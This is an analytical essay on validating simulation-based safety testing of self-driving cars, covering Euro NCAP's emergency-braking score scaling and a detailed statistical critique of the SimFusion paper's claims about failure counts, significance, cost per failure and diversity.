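The manufacturer documents its models and their limits, checks the code for errors, and compares simulated results with physical tests. Neither text sets a general numerical tolerance for this comparison, so the manufacturer has to define and justify an acceptable difference, and the assessor has to judge whether it fits the claim. An error of half a metre in stopping distance hardly matters if the simulated car stops 10 metres short of the pedestrian, but it could hide a collision if the car stops 30 centimetres short. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise want researchers to turn the UN's objectives into measurable limits for specific claims.

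Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, has used a more mechanical check in its emergency-braking assessments. The manufacturer predicted the car's result for every test in a grid of speeds. Testers ran a random sample on a track, divided the score the car earned by the score predicted for those tests, and multiplied the whole predicted score by that ratio. If the sample was predicted to earn 8 points and earned 7.2, a predicted total of 40 points became 36. This discourages optimistic predictions without requiring anyone to inspect the manufacturer's simulator. But it corrects only the total, so if the shortfall came from a single speed at which the car doesn't brake at all, the final score would barely show it.

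### SimFusion under the same questions

SimFusion, which chooses between a simple and a detailed simulator for each test, makes a good exercise because Sorokin and colleagues published the counts for every search. Their main claim is that SimFusion finds more failures in the same search time than either a search that uses only the detailed simulator or one that skips some simulations by using a surrogate, a model trained to predict a test's score.

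The measure fits a claim about broken rules better than one about danger. In the emergency-braking tests, the car fails if it comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian while moving at any speed. In the highway tests, it also fails if it ends up more than 2 metres from its goal, even if it drove safely. CARLA ran in steps of 0.15 seconds, and a car at 10 m/s travels 1.5 metres in that time. If the program records the distance only once per step, it can fail to detect some near misses.

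All the methods used the same search algorithm and the same time budget, and the researchers ran each search six times. The table gives the average number of failures per search. The *p*-values come from two-sided rank-sum tests on the published counts:

| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion | *p*, against detailed only | *p*, against surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 | 164 | 247 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
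| Cut-in | 129 | 88 | 177 | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Highway | 16 | 37 | 44 | 0.002 | 0.8 |

Sorokin and colleagues describe all the differences as statistically significant, but these counts support that claim in only four of the six comparisons. The advantage over the detailed simulator in the cut-in tests is probable but not firmly established, and it would not be significant in a two-sided test. The advantage over the surrogate in the highway tests could easily be chance, since the surrogate found more failures than SimFusion's best search in two of its six attempts.

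SimFusion's speed advantage depends on how often a team uses the method. For emergency braking, it needed 44 seconds of searching per failure, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator, CARLA, alone. Collecting its training data took another 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, that raises the figure to 62 seconds, which is still a large saving. A team that ran only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than with CARLA alone. None of these figures includes the time spent confirming the simple simulator's failures in CARLA.

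The gain is better supported than the explanation for it. To test the explanation, the researchers compared SimFusion with a version that picks the simulator for each test at random. SimFusion found 17% more failures than the random version with Autoware Mini and 22% more with FrenetiX, the highway planner. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from the learned choice of simulator and not merely from having two simulators. But SimFusion found 44 highway failures, 28 more than the detailed simulator alone. If that is 22% more than the random version found, the random version found about 36. The learned choice then accounts for about 8 of the 28 extra failures, and most of the gain comes from mixing simulators.

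The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, also make the prediction of agreement look better than it is. The researchers report scores of 0.86 to 0.87 for Autoware Mini and 0.75 for FrenetiX. With the agreement rates in the main text, a program that always predicted agreement would score 0.88 and 0.77.

Those rates, 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, are in doubt. Calculating them from the precision and recall in a footnote gives the same two figures, but swapped between the systems. The footnote also implies that the simple simulator produced more false alarms than missed failures, the opposite of what is reported in the main text. This matters because SimFusion accepts the simple simulator's result when a test passes. The replication package is public, so others should be able to check which version is right.

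For the same reason, SimFusion's count of failures is an unreliable estimate of how many exist. In the emergency-braking searches, it sent 1,011 of 2,458 tests to the simple simulator. If the 20% miss rate in the researchers' sample applied to all 1,011, the six searches overlooked about 200 failures while finding 1,481. The paper doesn't give the size of that sample.

Sorokin and colleagues also claim that SimFusion found the most diverse failures. They grouped similar failures into clusters, and SimFusion found failures in nearly all of them, the largest share of any method in all three scenarios. This is partly because it found more failures, and a larger set tends to fall into more clusters. On their other measure, which is higher when failures are spread evenly over the clusters, SimFusion averaged 0.45, below the 0.53 of the detailed simulator alone, because many of its failures were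 alike.

The tests cover only one crossing pedestrian, one vehicle cutting in, and one straight highway. Autoware Mini drives a Lexus at the University of Tartu and FrenetiX drives a Volkswagen van in Munich, but the researchers made no runs with either vehicle. A "validated" failure is one that also happened in the CARLA or BeamNG simulator. An engineer who plans several searches can reasonably use SimFusion to find more of the failures that her detailed simulator can show, but she has no evidence yet of how many would also occur in the Lexus or the van.
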